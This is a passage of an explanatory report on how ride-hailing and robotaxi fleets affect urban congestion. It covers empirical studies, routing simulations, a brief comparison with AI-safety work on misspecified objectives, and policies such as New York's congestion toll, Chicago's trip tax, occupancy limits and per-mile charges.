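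Some such findings may be due to chance. Researchers who find no average effect may then look at subgroups, and the more subgroups they test, the more likely one is to show an effect by chance. In the meta-analysis, 42 per cent of papers with no significant main effect reported differences between groups, compared with 20 per cent of the others, though that gap could also be due to chance. Density is a more convincing factor than most because several teams have tested it.

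The role of transit is less clear. *The Cost of Convenience*, by Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, found that driving on main roads and hours of delay rose after ride-hailing arrived in American cities, with larger effects where more people had used transit or carpools. But Krishnamurthy and Ngo found in an earlier draft of their study that freeway delay fell in counties with high transit ridership, especially those with rail. Ride-hailing may affect city streets and freeways differently.

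Hall lists existing transit service, population density, parking costs and regulation among the local factors that researchers need to study. But studies of different places also differ in their data, their definition of ride-hailing and how they estimate the counterfactual. Applying the same method to many cities, with records of actual trips, would help to separate the effects of local factors from those of differences between the studies. Following cities for longer would also help, since only 21 per cent of the papers estimate a long-run effect and Hall expects changes in land use to take decades.

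For now, there is good evidence that ride-hailing worsens traffic in dense, congested districts where many people use it, including San Francisco and the busiest parts of the Indian cities. Results for compact American areas point the same way. There is also fairly good evidence that buses lose passengers. Grant and Sturgeon (2024), writing after the meta-analysis's search ended in September 2022, estimate that transit in the San Francisco Bay Area loses more than 10 per cent of its passengers in the long term.

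There is not good evidence that ride-hailing worsens congestion in sprawling areas, less populated counties, or mid-sized metropolitan areas taken as a whole. The same is true of Europe, where Cairncross and colleagues found only one estimate of the effect on travel time. That study, Fageda (2021), found that journeys took 3.5 per cent less time after Uber arrived, and that the improvement was larger in cities with fewer restrictions on ride-hailing.

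## Is the optimisation at fault, or cheap car travel?

Cheap car travel probably caused more of the congestion than the optimisation did. In San Francisco, a fleet with no empty miles would still have added more than half as much driving as the real one did. But the way a company runs its fleet matters too. In simulations, the effect on traffic can be small or large depending on how many cars are on the street and what the idle ones do.

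At least four explanations fit the finding that ride-hailing slowed traffic in some cities, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Missing cost: the software's objective leaves out delay to other people | A fleet could serve the same passengers with much less delay if its software counted that delay |
| Cheaper trips: better matching cuts fares and waits, so people travel more by car | Driving per trip falls while total driving rises |
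| Unpriced roads: no driver pays for delaying others, and ride-hailing is one case | Private cars do similar harm on the same roads at the same hours |
| Drivers and rivals: drivers' choices and competing companies produce the empty miles | Empty driving falls sharply when one company controls every car |

All four can be true at once, but they call for different remedies, so it matters how much each explains.

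### More efficient cars, more driving

UberX cars carried passengers for a larger share of their distance than taxis in the same cities. If empty driving were the whole problem, replacing taxis with Ubers would have reduced traffic.

In a hypothetical city, taxis make 10,000 four-mile trips a day. If they drive empty for the same share of miles as real taxis did, each trip takes ten miles of driving, for a total of 100,000 miles a day. A ride-hailing company then replaces the taxis and needs only 6.4 miles per trip. If people kept making the same trips, driving would fall by 36,000 miles a day.

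But the new service is cheaper and arrives sooner, so people use it more. Suppose that 40 per cent of the new trips replace a four-mile drive in a private car. Each new trip takes 6.4 miles of driving and replaces an average of 1.6, so it adds 4.8 miles, and 7,500 new trips cancel the saving. With 50,000 new trips, the city has 204,000 more miles of driving a day than before, although each trip takes 36 per cent less driving than a taxi trip did. Economists call this a rebound effect.

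Better matching caused only part of ride-hailing's growth. *On the inefficiency of ride-sourcing services towards urban congestion* (Beojone and Geroliminis, 2020) points out that ride-hailing companies also avoided the limits on fleet size and fares that most cities impose on taxis. More cars and lower fares would have attracted passengers even with mediocre software. Lyft's switching tests are better evidence of the effect of matching because they changed only the matching system, and the company still estimated a gain of millions of rides.

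Making dispatch even more efficient could still reduce total driving, though. If new software halved the empty driving in the invented city, from 2.4 miles a trip to 1.2, it would save 72,000 miles a day at 60,000 trips. Each extra trip would then add 3.6 miles, so ridership would have to grow by a third to cancel the saving. Driving per trip would fall by only 19 per cent, so even if fares fell by as much, ridership would have to rise by a much larger percentage than fares dropped.

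The extra rides also benefit the people who take them. Hall cites an estimate that UberX riders gain $1.60 in benefit, beyond the fare, for every dollar they spend. That easily exceeds the external cost of roughly $1 a trip that Ward and colleagues found for passengers who would otherwise have taken transit, walked or cycled. But the $1.60 is an average, and someone who takes a ride only because the fare dropped by a dollar gains less than a dollar from it, while delaying other people as much as any other passenger does.

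The San Francisco results give a rough idea of what better dispatch could have achieved. Each mile that a ride-hailing car drove there displaced 0.31 miles of other driving, so it added 0.69 miles to the total. If between a fifth and a third of the fleet's miles were empty, eliminating all of those would have cut the added driving to between 0.36 and 0.49 miles for each mile originally driven, leaving 52 to 71 per cent of the extra driving, along with the stops to let people in and out.

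### Would private cars do the same harm?

Hall describes the costs of ride-hailing as the familiar unpriced costs of cars in general, and the evidence mostly supports this. By the Carnegie Mellon estimates, congestion, crashes and noise cost other people about $1 for a ride-hail trip and 60 cents for the same trip by private car, so most of the harm would occur even if passengers drove themselves. Traffic delay in San Francisco would also have grown by an estimated 22 per cent without ride-hailing.

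In Manhattan's central business district, however, private cars account for only a third of the miles driven, according to Hall.

Parking is one likely reason why ride-hailing in particular grew so fast in city centres, a trend that unpriced roads don't explain. Drivers going downtown have to find a space and often pay for it, which discourages some trips, as a road charge would. Ride-hailing passengers don't have to park, or even own a car. When the apps arrived, scarce parking became less effective at limiting traffic in cities that had relied on it.

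Reducing empty miles without changing the price of road use can make congestion worse. Hall describes a model by Zhang and Nie of a city with a centre and an outer zone. In the model, a regulator requires companies to keep their cars occupied for a minimum share of the time, and the companies comply by cutting fares in the centre. Fewer cars cruise empty, but the low fares attract so many extra trips that traffic gets worse. The result is theoretical, but it shows why the empty share alone is a poor measure of the harm.

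### Taking away the driver

Waymo's robotaxis in California drove 41 per cent of their distance empty in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about a third for Toronto's human-driven fleet. If drivers' choices caused most of the empty miles, the robotaxis' share should have been far lower. Much of the empty driving must therefore come from uneven demand, which both kinds of fleet face.

The comparison is still a weak test, because the two fleets differ in size and territory. Waymo's cars are thinly spread and moving into new areas, and Zoox's figures suggest that a very small fleet can sharply cut its share of empty miles as it grows. If Waymo had as many cars and riders per square mile as Uber, it might drive a smaller share of its miles empty than human drivers do.

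Waymo's trips are getting longer, which lowers its share of empty miles even if its dispatching hasn't improved. A convincing test would compare robotaxis and human drivers in the same districts at the same hours, with similar numbers of cars. The present figures show that complete control of a fleet doesn't eliminate empty miles, but not how many it saves.

Drivers strongly influence how many cars are on the street. For example, they worked longer hours after Uber raised its fares. But Uber had set the fares, so even here it is hard to separate the company's decisions from the drivers'. A robotaxi operator chooses the number of cars directly.

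### Splitting a city between companies

When companies compete, they need more idle cars between them to offer the same pickup times. In the simple pickup model used earlier, a single company with 80 idle cars could offer pickups of two and a half minutes. Four companies with equal shares of the market would each need 80 idle cars to match that, or 320 in total. If they had only 80 between them, the average pickup would take five minutes, so cars would drive empty for twice as long to reach each passenger.

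Uber and Lyft avoid some duplicate empty driving because they share many of their drivers. Several rival robotaxi fleets, each tied to its own app, could therefore drive more empty miles than Uber and Lyft do now, even with better software.

Merging competing fleets would help, but it could give one company too much power over riders. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, describes Uber and Lyft as a duopoly in most American cities and expects economies of scale to concentrate the robotaxi market as well. It warns that a dominant company could exploit riders once other ways of travelling had disappeared. High fares would reduce traffic, but a monopolist would raise them where riders had the fewest alternatives, and those places may not be the most congested.

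### Can empty cars move without making traffic worse?

Zhang, Rossi and Pavone (2016) proved in *Routing Autonomous Vehicles in Congested Transportation Networks* that, under certain conditions, moving empty cars to where passengers will want them doesn't have to worsen congestion, even though it puts more vehicles on the road.

The model represents a city as a network of roads, each with a fixed capacity. Traffic moves at the speed limit as long as it stays within that capacity. The operator knows how many people want to travel between each pair of places per hour, and chooses the route of every car. The main assumption is that the network is symmetric, meaning the roads into any district can carry as many cars in total as the roads out of it. The theorem is that if the cars with passengers fit on such a network, the operator can always find routes on which the empty cars fit too.

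For example, suppose the roads into a business district can carry 1,000 cars an hour, and so can the roads out. In the morning, 900 cars an hour bring passengers in and 300 take passengers out. The other 600 have to leave empty, which brings the outbound traffic to 900. The empty cars travel against the main flow, where the roads have enough capacity for them.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose surplus cars were stuck in a district because every road out was full. More cars would then be entering the district than leaving it, so the roads in would need more capacity than the roads out, which contradicts the assumption of symmetry. An earlier simulation of a nine-station network, in *Control of Robotic Mobility-On-Demand Systems* (2014), showed a similar pattern. Empty cars increased average road use but rarely added to traffic on the busiest road.

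Zhang and his co-authors checked maps of New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and other large American cities and found their road networks highly symmetric. But the fleet shares those roads with other traffic, which may leave more room in one direction than the other. Suppose the roads around a district can carry 1,000 cars an hour each way. In the evening, 800 private cars an hour leave and 200 enter, while 700 ride-hailing cars bring passengers in for dinner and 100 take passengers out. The roads can carry this traffic, which comes to 900 cars an hour in each direction. But another 600 ride-hailing cars have to leave empty each hour, which would raise outbound traffic to 1,500.

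The model also assumes that a car causes no delay until a road reaches capacity, but under the Bureau of Public Roads formula each car causes some delay well before that. The team used that formula to calculate travel times in a test on Manhattan's streets, with about 17,000 taxi trips from one evening in 2012. Moving the empty cars made passengers' trips 2.12 per cent longer. When the team halved the capacity of the northbound avenues, the increase was still only 4.12 per cent.

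In a second test, 7,000 simulated cars received about 55,000 requests over two hours. One version of the software limited empty trips to the spare capacity on each road, while the other chose where to send empty cars without taking the roads into account.

| | Counting congestion | Ignoring congestion |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of empty cars being repositioned | 204 | 1,489 |
| Average wait | 164 seconds | 406 seconds |
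| Trips completed | 49,585 | 42,219 |

Accounting for congestion improved the service for the fleet's own passengers. This is encouraging, but the simulation treats other traffic as a fixed reduction in road capacity, so all the delay it measures falls on the fleet. A company whose cars make up 7 per cent of traffic would get far less of the benefit. The theorem also assumes that a fixed number of people want to travel, so it doesn't cover passengers whom a good service attracts from the bus.

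### A fleet that maximises revenue

Beojone and Geroliminis also held demand fixed, but asked what happens when a company chooses its fleet to maximise revenue. They used records of nearly 200,000 taxi trips in central Shenzhen and simulated three hours with a rush in the middle. At the peak, 68,000 people an hour set out in private cars and 12,000 requested a ride. In the simulation, all vehicles move at the same speed, which falls as more of them are on the streets. Idle ride-hailing cars drive around at random until the software assigns them a passenger.

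In this model, a larger fleet shortens waits but slows everybody down. The shortest average passenger journey, including the wait, was 15.6 minutes, with 2,500 cars and 90 per cent of passengers willing to share. When fares were fixed, revenue was highest with 5,500 cars and no sharing, but journeys took 37 per cent longer, or about 21 minutes.

Part of the 37 per cent comes from passengers' unwillingness to share, not from the company's objective. When only 30 per cent of passengers were willing, journeys were 13 per cent longer than in the best case, even with a fleet of the right size for keeping delay down.

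Parking made an even bigger difference. When idle cars went to parking lots near busy areas instead of wandering, the penalty for maximising revenue fell to 7 per cent at most. With 3,000 cars and no sharing, the fleet had spent 4,860 vehicle hours cruising. With parking, it instead spent 428 hours driving to the lots, and people in private cars spent 6 per cent less time on the road. But the shortest waits the service could offer rose by about a minute.

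Sharing alone didn't reduce the total distance driven. Shared rides occupy fewer cars, and in this simulation the empty cars keep driving. As the proportion of passengers willing to share went from zero to 90 per cent, the time the same 3,000 cars spent cruising rose from 4,860 to 5,584 hours.

Random cruising probably exaggerates the harm, since drivers in Toronto seem to stand still for nearly half of their empty time. The parking lots also have a space for every car in the fleet, which few city centres could provide. The simulated company counts revenue but not the cost of its cars. That is fair for a company whose drivers bring their own, but a robotaxi operator would stop adding cars sooner.

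The two simulations are compatible, since one shows what a well-coordinated fleet could do and the other shows what a company might do if it had no reason to limit delay. They support the missing-cost explanation, because the same demand led to very different traffic depending on how the fleet operated. Real fleets fall between perfect routing and random wandering, so neither study shows how large the effect is in an actual city.

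The operator's failure to account for delay is also partly a problem of unpriced roads. An operator that included delay in its fares would charge its passengers for road use, which almost no other driver pays for.

### Is this an AI safety problem?

AI safety researchers study a similar kind of harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) counts negative side effects among the problems that come from giving a system the wrong objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) retells that paper's example of a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot has no reason to go round it, because the reward covers only boxes. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) quotes the 2016 paper's general point, that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express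 indifference over other aspects".

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) classifies the side effects of AI systems by severity, frequency and how far the system can avoid them, and argues that significant but non-catastrophic ones deserve equal attention. Traffic delay is of this type, since one car delays each of the others by only a fraction of a second, but a fleet causes these delays all day.

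Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's reward to a contract. No contract covers every circumstance, because people can't foresee them all and some things are too hard to measure or too costly to write down. For the same reasons, they argue, mistakes in specifying rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also borrow a warning from economics that teachers paid according to test scores may neglect whatever the tests don't measure. Likewise, a self-driving car is easy to reward for arriving quickly but hard to reward for helping traffic flow, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving overall.

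In ride-hailing, waiting times correspond to the test scores. Companies measure them closely and keep spare cars on the street to shorten them, but none of the published objectives include the delay those cars cause. The parallel isn't perfect, because pursuing short waits also leads to better matches, which save empty miles.

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, apply this reasoning to fleets of automated vehicles. They argue that the risks of reinforcement learning arise when designers specify the task, so checking the system's behaviour afterwards isn't enough. On their account, an operator whose fleet covers a whole city in effect decides which unspecified harms the public will bear. One of their examples is road wear, which a fleet will concentrate on certain highways if its routing favours them as safer or faster. They want operators to document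 what a system optimises, which measures they considered and why they chose the ones they used.

The analogy holds in one important respect. The software is optimised for a goal that the company can measure, and that goal leaves out congestion, which affects everybody on the road. Making the software better at meeting the goal doesn't correct this omission, which matters more as the fleet grows.

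Ride-hailing congestion is a weaker example of a machine failing where a person would have done better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that a human mover would walk round a vase in the way, because law, custom and the fear of blame fill the gaps in the contract. No such custom makes motorists consider the delay they cause other drivers, and they ignored it long before software dispatched cars.

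Congestion also does not fit the definition of an accident that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes from Amodei and colleagues, in which a designer has an objective in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". In 2013, more traffic may have been an unexpected result. By 2019, Uber and Lyft had paid consultants to estimate their share of driving and had read studies that blamed them for delay. They disputed how much they were to blame, but the claim that they added to congestion could no longer have surprised them.

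The biggest difference is in whose goals diverge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from a designer and an AI system that in principle share a goal, and problems arise when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. Ride-hailing software that raises revenue does what its owner wants, and the conflict is between the company and other road users.

Even if a city gave an operator a free and perfectly accurate figure for the delay that each of its cars causes, the operator would have a financial reason to leave it out of its objective, so the problem is not one of specification. In the earlier example of an empty robotaxi on a full road, the company gains $1.55 by sending the car, even after counting the delay to its own fleet, and bears none of the $2.55 of delay to other people. If it held the car back, its customers would wait longer and some would switch to a rival. Hadfield-Menell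 and Hadfield describe this problem too, in the part of their paper about markets. Private decisions serve everyone's interests only under strict conditions, one of which is that effects on third parties have a price.

Part of the problem is an error in what the systems are set up to optimise. The published systems also leave out the delay that each car causes to the rest of its own fleet, and that delay costs the company money. An operator with enough cars to slow itself down has a reason to correct this without pressure from a city.

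## How could the cost to roads be built into the fleet's objective?

A city could charge the operator for the delay its cars cause other people. The software would then count that charge alongside fares and running costs, and drop trips that do more harm than they are worth. The charges and limits cities have tried are much cruder. New York's toll has reduced traffic, but its small flat charge on each ride-hail trip has barely changed how far ride-hail cars drive. Limits on empty driving can backfire, because a company can meet them by filling its cars with people who would have taken the train.

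### A price or a limit

Let x stand for everything the operator decides, including fares, the number of cars on the street, which car serves which rider and where empty cars go. An operator that has to pay for delay chooses x so as to

maximise P(x) − p × D(x)

P(x) is the fleet's profit, D(x) is the delay it causes everyone else, in vehicle hours, and p is the price of a vehicle hour.

If companies pay for the delay they cause, the city doesn't have to decide which empty trips are wasteful. In the earlier example, an empty robotaxi gains $1.55 for its company by driving down a full road and costs other people $2.55 in delay. With p at $30 an hour, the value of time assumed there, the company would pay that $2.55 and lose $1, so the car would stay where it is. On the same road at half capacity, the trip would cause only 22 seconds of delay, worth 18 cents, so the car would go.

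A hard limit applies to something easier to measure, such as the share of miles that the fleet drives empty, E(x). The operator's problem is then to

maximise P(x), provided that E(x) is no more than L.

This treats full and half-empty roads alike. The company will give up the empty trips that earn it least, which may be late at night, when they delay hardly anyone.

A limit works well when harm rises sharply at a known point and the city can directly limit what causes it. If an airport kerb has room for 20 cars, the twenty-first blocks the lane, so it makes sense to hold cars back, as Uber's ExpressMatch does. Delay on ordinary streets builds up more gradually, and the operator knows better than the city which trips it can drop with little loss. Both are reasons to charge a price instead, although the city can't be sure how much driving a given price will prevent.

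A proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, would combine the two. New York would choose a target speed and adjust its tolls every three or six minutes to achieve it. The city could then set tolls using only the speed of traffic, without having to put a price on each minute of delay.

### What the software would need to know

To price a single trip, the operator needs to estimate how much one more car would delay everyone else on each road. It knows how fast its own cars are moving but not how many other vehicles are around them. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, their speed is enough to estimate the delay, because the delay a car causes others is always four times the delay it suffers. The factor of four would need to be checked against local traffic.

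The company needs a separate estimate of the delay from stops, since a car that halts in a traffic lane adds no miles. It also needs to estimate the effect of routing separately, because other drivers may change their own routes when the fleet moves to a different street. To set fares, it must predict how many riders a higher price would deter.

*Mitigating traffic congestion induced by Transportation Network Companies* (Zhang and Nie, 2022) combines several of these elements in a model of Chicago with a dense centre, a surrounding area and a single ride-hailing company. Riders choose between a solo ride, a pooled ride and transit, while the number of people driving their own cars stays fixed. The company sets fares and drivers' pay, and its cars slow traffic.

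When the simulated company ignored its own effect on traffic speeds, it hired too many drivers, made congestion worse and earned less profit than it could have, even though ride-hailing produced only about 5 per cent of the traffic in the model. This fits the earlier argument that the operator of a large fleet has a selfish reason to count the delay it causes, but the simulated company has no rivals.

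Zhang and Nie also gave the company a different goal, total welfare:

riders' benefit + company revenue − drivers' cost of working − delay to private motorists

A company with this goal would carry almost nobody within the centre, where transit is good, and would pool nearly all trips between the centre and the surrounding area. Almost half the drivers would leave. Profit would be the lowest of any version, which helps explain why no company has adopted this goal voluntarily. Even then, average speeds would be at most 2 mph higher than with the profit-seeking company.

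Cities rarely have the live traffic data that ride-hailing companies have. Hall asks whether a contract could tie surcharges to congestion so that companies have a reason to reveal what they know and act on it, but the question remains open.

### New York charges cars $9 and Uber trips $1.50

Since 5 January 2025, most drivers have had to pay $9 to take a car into Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day. They pay once a day, however far they drive. Uber and Lyft passengers instead pay $1.50 for each trip to, from, within or through the zone, and taxi passengers pay 75 cents. Passengers who share a ride get no discount.

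The state's Traffic Mobility Review Board estimated that a taxi made 12 trips a day in the zone and an app-based car six. Dividing $9 by those numbers gives the per-trip charges of 75 cents and $1.50, so each vehicle pays about as much in a day as a private car does. The MTA, the state transport authority that runs the toll, says in its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) that the per-trip plan was meant to protect drivers' jobs.

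Ostrovsky and Yang (2024) criticised this reasoning in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing* before the toll began. A commuter who drives in, parks, and drives out pays $9 a day, or $4.50 a trip. That is three times what an Uber passenger pays and six times what a taxi passenger pays. Ostrovsky and Yang assumed that taxis and Ubers also drive empty half the time, so an equal charge for equal driving would be $4.50 / 0.5, or $9 for each paid trip.

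The gap is smaller than this suggests. MTA figures for 2025 show that taxis and app-based cars had a passenger for 62 per cent of their miles in and around the zone, which would bring the equal charge down to about $7.30. Passengers also pay an older state surcharge on trips south of 96th Street, which is $2.75 for Uber and Lyft and $2.50 for taxis. An Uber passenger therefore pays a total of $4.25 in congestion charges for a trip in the zone.

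In an updated version of the paper, Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) calculate that drivers of private cars paid an average of only $4.57 per entry in the toll's first month, after off-peak rates, credits for tunnel tolls and exemptions. By that measure, ride-hail passengers were already paying roughly their share. The criticism is strongest for the daytime, when the streets are busiest and a driver without a discount pays the full $9.

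One proposal is to charge taxis and ride-hail cars by distance, and only at peak times. A flat charge falls hardest on short trips, which cause the least congestion. For a taxi trip of about 0.8 miles, charging by the mile would reduce a flat increase of $6.50 to $2.57.

### What the toll has done so far

The MTA compared 2025 with the same months of 2024:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Vehicles entering the zone | −11% |
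| Miles driven by all vehicles in the zone | −7.1% |
| Average speed during peak toll hours | +4.6% |
| Miles driven by taxis, Ubers and Lyfts | −0.7% |
| Miles they drove while cruising for passengers | −1.1% |

The speed and taxi figures also include the two highways along the edges of the zone. On weekdays, taxis and ride-hail cars drove slightly more than before.

Estimates of the speed gain vary. Slides published by the Transportation Research Board in June 2026 show that trips entirely within the zone were only 1 per cent faster in 2025, at 8.50 mph instead of 8.45. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) use Google Maps data to estimate a gain of 11 per cent. They estimated how fast traffic would have moved without the toll using a form of synthetic control, the method behind the Vancouver study.

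A comparison with the previous year understates the toll's benefit if traffic would have slowed without it. Bus speeds in and around the zone fell in each of the two years before the toll and then rose by 2.3 per cent, so an existing slowdown probably explains part of the difference.

The toll's effect was not much clearer by October 2026. According to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), fewer vehicles were entering the zone than in the toll's first year, but the city's indicator of yellow-taxi speeds had fallen.

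Private drivers and other vehicles accounted for nearly all of the fall in mileage, as the size of the charges would suggest. Ostrovsky and Yang put the average ride-hail fare for these trips at $40 and assume a 1 per cent rise in price reduces trips by 0.6 per cent. An extra $1.50 would then deter only about 2 per cent of riders. The charge is also the same whether the car drives half a mile or five miles to reach its next passenger, so it gives the operator no reason to change its dispatching.

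How much this weakens the toll depends on taxis' and ride-hail cars' share of traffic. The review board put that share at 52 per cent, but the MTA's mileage estimates imply a lower one. In 2024 these vehicles drove about 850,000 miles a day in the zone and on the adjoining highways, or 18 to 22 per cent of the 3.9 to 4.7 million miles that all vehicles drove there. Even if they drove all those miles on the zone's own streets, their share there would be no more than about a third. Ostrovsky and Yang counted many more taxis and Ubers than private cars from the roadside on Fifth Avenue, but a busy Midtown avenue may not represent the whole zone.

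The older surcharge had a larger effect on riders. It reduced taxi and ride-hail trips in Manhattan by 11 per cent but did not ease congestion, according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's ride-hailing fee failed to ease Manhattan traffic*, a summary of research by Daniel Vignon and Yanchao Li. Private cars, which paid no toll in 2019, may have taken up the space. Taxi and ride-hail drivers may also have spent more time looking for the remaining passengers.

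### Who pays a tax on trips?

In January 2020, Chicago raised its tax on ride-hailing from 72 cents a trip to $3 for trips that start or end downtown and $1.25 for others. The lower rate also applied to pooled trips downtown. The increase made the tax the highest of its kind in the United States, according to *Do Minorities Pay More for Congestion Taxes* (Leccese, 2022).

Hall reports that a later version of Leccese's study and a 2025 paper by Tarduno both found that passengers bear most of the cost of such taxes. Drivers can easily change their hours, so a company that tried to take the tax out of their pay would soon be short of cars. Passing the tax on to passengers helps reduce traffic, because a tax that left fares unchanged would not deter anyone from taking a ride.

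A ride-hailing tax falls more heavily on people with poor transit and no car, who mostly keep riding and pay it, than on people who can switch to good transit nearby. Leccese found that minority neighbourhoods in Chicago paid a disproportionate share for this reason. A tax limited to downtown trips at busy hours would spare some of these riders, but Hall cites a survey by Lehe and colleagues in which 78 per cent of 51 American ride-hailing taxes charge a flat rate regardless of the type of trip.

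Exempting a close substitute also weakens a charge's effect. Chicago's increase did not apply to taxis, and Ostrovsky and Yang cite Leccese's finding that some riders switched to them. In New York's toll zone, taxi trips rose by 17 per cent in 2025 while Uber and Lyft trips fell by 4.5 per cent. The lower charge on taxis may have contributed, but the MTA notes that taxi trips had been growing since March 2024, helped by a programme that lets apps send riders to yellow taxis.

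### Capping the company's cut

Vignon and colleagues propose limiting the commission, which is the difference between what the rider pays and what the driver receives. Suppose a company charges $20 for a ride, pays the driver $12 and keeps $8. If the city caps the commission at $5, the company can no longer profit by raising fares, only by serving more rides.

Capping a dominant company's share of each fare corrects its high prices, but cheaper rides also mean more traffic. Zhang and Nie describe a version in which the city would combine a cap for solo rides with either a congestion toll on drivers or separate fees for solo and pooled trips. Hall adds that the cap should be higher for pooled rides, which cause less congestion per passenger. It should also be set in dollars, because a company limited to a percentage could still earn more by raising fares.

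The evidence for these caps is theoretical. Cities would also need to redesign them for robotaxis. With no driver to pay, the company keeps the whole fare, so a city would have to estimate what each trip costs to provide or regulate the fare directly.

### How a limit on empty cars can fill the streets

In 2019, New York tried to cap the time ride-hail cars spent without a passenger at 31 per cent of their working time. The companies challenged the rule and a state judge annulled it, so it was never fully tested. In Zhang and Nie's model, a rule of this kind makes traffic in the centre worse, and a simple example shows why.

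Suppose a city centre has 100 ride-hail cars, 60 with passengers and 40 without. The city orders the company to keep its cars occupied at least 75 per cent of the time. The company could comply in either of these ways:

| | With passengers | Empty | Total | Occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| Remove empty cars | 60 | 20 | 80 | 75% |
| Attract more riders | 120 | 40 | 160 | 75% |

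The city wants the company to remove empty cars. But with fewer cars waiting, pickups take longer and some riders give up, which makes the target harder to reach. Attracting more riders avoids this problem.

The algebra shows why the company would cut its fares. Let O be the number of occupied cars, V the number of empty ones and m the required share. The rule says that O/(O + V) must be at least m, which is the same as

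(1 − m)O − mV ≥ 0.

Optimisation software typically handles a limit like this by adding it to the objective with a weight, λ, and raising the weight until the company complies. Zhang and Nie solved their model this way. The company then maximises

P + λ[(1 − m)O − mV].

Each empty car now costs λm, as the city intended. But each occupied car earns a bonus of λ(1 − m), although it takes up as much road as an empty one. With m at 75 per cent, the bonus for an occupied car is a third of the penalty for an empty one. A company that receives this bonus in the centre will lower its prices there.

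The simulated company lowered fares for both solo and pooled trips within the centre. It raised fares for trips into the centre and lowered them for trips out, so that cars would leave with passengers aboard. The low central fares drew people from transit, the only alternative in the model. A mild limit brought more ride-hail cars into the centre than before.

The average wait for riders who started in the centre also rose, from about six minutes to well over ten, as the required occupancy went from 40 to 70 per cent. Under the strictest limit, drivers lost almost 40 per cent of their net benefit from the work and the company lost more than 20 per cent of its profit. Private motorists gained overall because roads outside the centre and between the two zones became faster, but everyone else's losses were larger.

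Zhang and Nie compared this with a fee of up to $2 on each solo trip to, from or within the centre. The fee worked best of the policies they tested. At $2, it reduced congestion costs about a third as much as the welfare-maximising company would, and left waits almost unchanged. It worked mainly by moving solo riders into pooled trips and barely reduced empty driving.

A fee for entering the centre, from which pooled trips were exempt, did less than half as much good. Once the fee exceeded $1.60, the company stopped offering pooled rides within the centre.

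These results depend on the assumptions that riders would otherwise take transit and that pooling is more popular than it has been since the pandemic. If few riders want to pool, a fee on solo trips can work only by deterring those trips. The flaw in the occupancy rule applies to any target stated as a ratio, because a company can raise the numerator when the city wants it to lower the denominator.

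A direct limit on the number of cars avoids that flaw. New York already restricts for-hire vehicle licences, and its taxi commission considers congestion, driver pay and the market for electric cars before deciding whether to issue more (NYC TLC, 2026). But a citywide limit can't stop the licensed cars from all heading to Midtown at six o'clock.

### New York's pay formula and the lockouts

New York also built utilisation into drivers' pay. Since 2019 the taxi commission has required Uber and Lyft to pay at least a minimum for each trip:

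minimum pay = (rate per mile × miles + rate per minute × minutes) / utilisation rate

The utilisation rate here is a share of working time, and dividing pay by it compensates drivers for the time they spend waiting. The original rates were 63.1 cents a mile and 28.7 cents a minute, and the utilisation rate was 58 per cent. Pay for a four-mile, 20-minute trip was $8.26 before dividing by the utilisation rate and $14.25 after. If utilisation fell to 50 per cent, the same trip would cost the company $16.53.

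This is closer to a price than the 2019 limit was, since companies can have as many idle drivers as they are willing to pay for. They have a reason to keep fewer cars waiting because doing so holds down pay per trip.

In 2024, Uber and Lyft responded by locking drivers out of their apps when demand was low. A driver who can't log in doesn't count as working. If 50 of 100 drivers have passengers and the company locks out 14 of the others, measured utilisation rises from 50 to 58 per cent with no extra passengers. The minimum for the example trip would then be $14.25 again.

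This defeated the purpose of the formula for the drivers, who lost paid work and still had to wait for the app to readmit them. Traffic falls if fourteen drivers go home while they wait, but if they drive around until they can log back in, it stays the same and the records no longer include their driving.

The commission restricted lockouts and raised minimum pay in 2025. The restriction protects drivers from losing access to work at short notice, but it also removes one way of taking surplus cars off the road. A company can still hire fewer drivers, which is slower but leaves fewer people waiting in their cars.

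A robotaxi operator has no drivers to lock out, so this loophole would take another form. If the city counted only cars available for requests, the operator could mark an empty car as unavailable while it drove to another district.

### California's Clean Miles Standard

California's Clean Miles Standard, which the state's Air Resources Board adopted in 2021, limited ride-hailing companies' greenhouse gas emissions per passenger mile. The limit was to fall to zero by 2030, when 90 per cent of the companies' miles were to be electric.

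Measuring emissions per passenger mile gives companies credit for reducing empty driving. If every car emits 300 grams a mile and a third of the miles are empty, the fleet emits 450 grams per passenger mile. Cutting the empty share to a fifth would lower that to 375 grams. But making half the miles electric, without any change in dispatching, would lower it from 450 to 225.

Once every car is electric, the emissions figure is zero however far the cars drive empty. That is reasonable for an emissions rule, but it means the standard no longer discourages empty miles. A fully electric robotaxi fleet could drive 40 per cent of its miles empty and still meet the limit.

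### Charging robotaxis by the mile

Robotaxis make more exact charges practical. In *Yellows and Ubers Deserve Their Own Congestion Pricing Policy Lane*, Komanoff (2021) explained that charging every car by the minute would require access to its GPS, which he did not expect soon. He suggested starting with regulated fleets and proposed a charge on empty ride-hail cars. A later opinion piece in Streetsblog NYC, *A Fairer – And Better Way*, proposed replacing New York's flat surcharges with a fee for each minute in the congestion zone. Its model predicts that the toll would then raise average speeds by 5.1 per cent instead of 4.3 per cent, while bringing in the same revenue.

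In July 2026, Open Plans called on cities to explore fees on vehicle miles after its study of robotaxis in New York. Streetsblog NYC reported that Waymo's reply emphasised kerb parking, which would let empty cars stop driving. A mileage fee would complement this by giving operators more reason to park. Free kerb space in Manhattan would be a subsidy, but the city could charge for that too.

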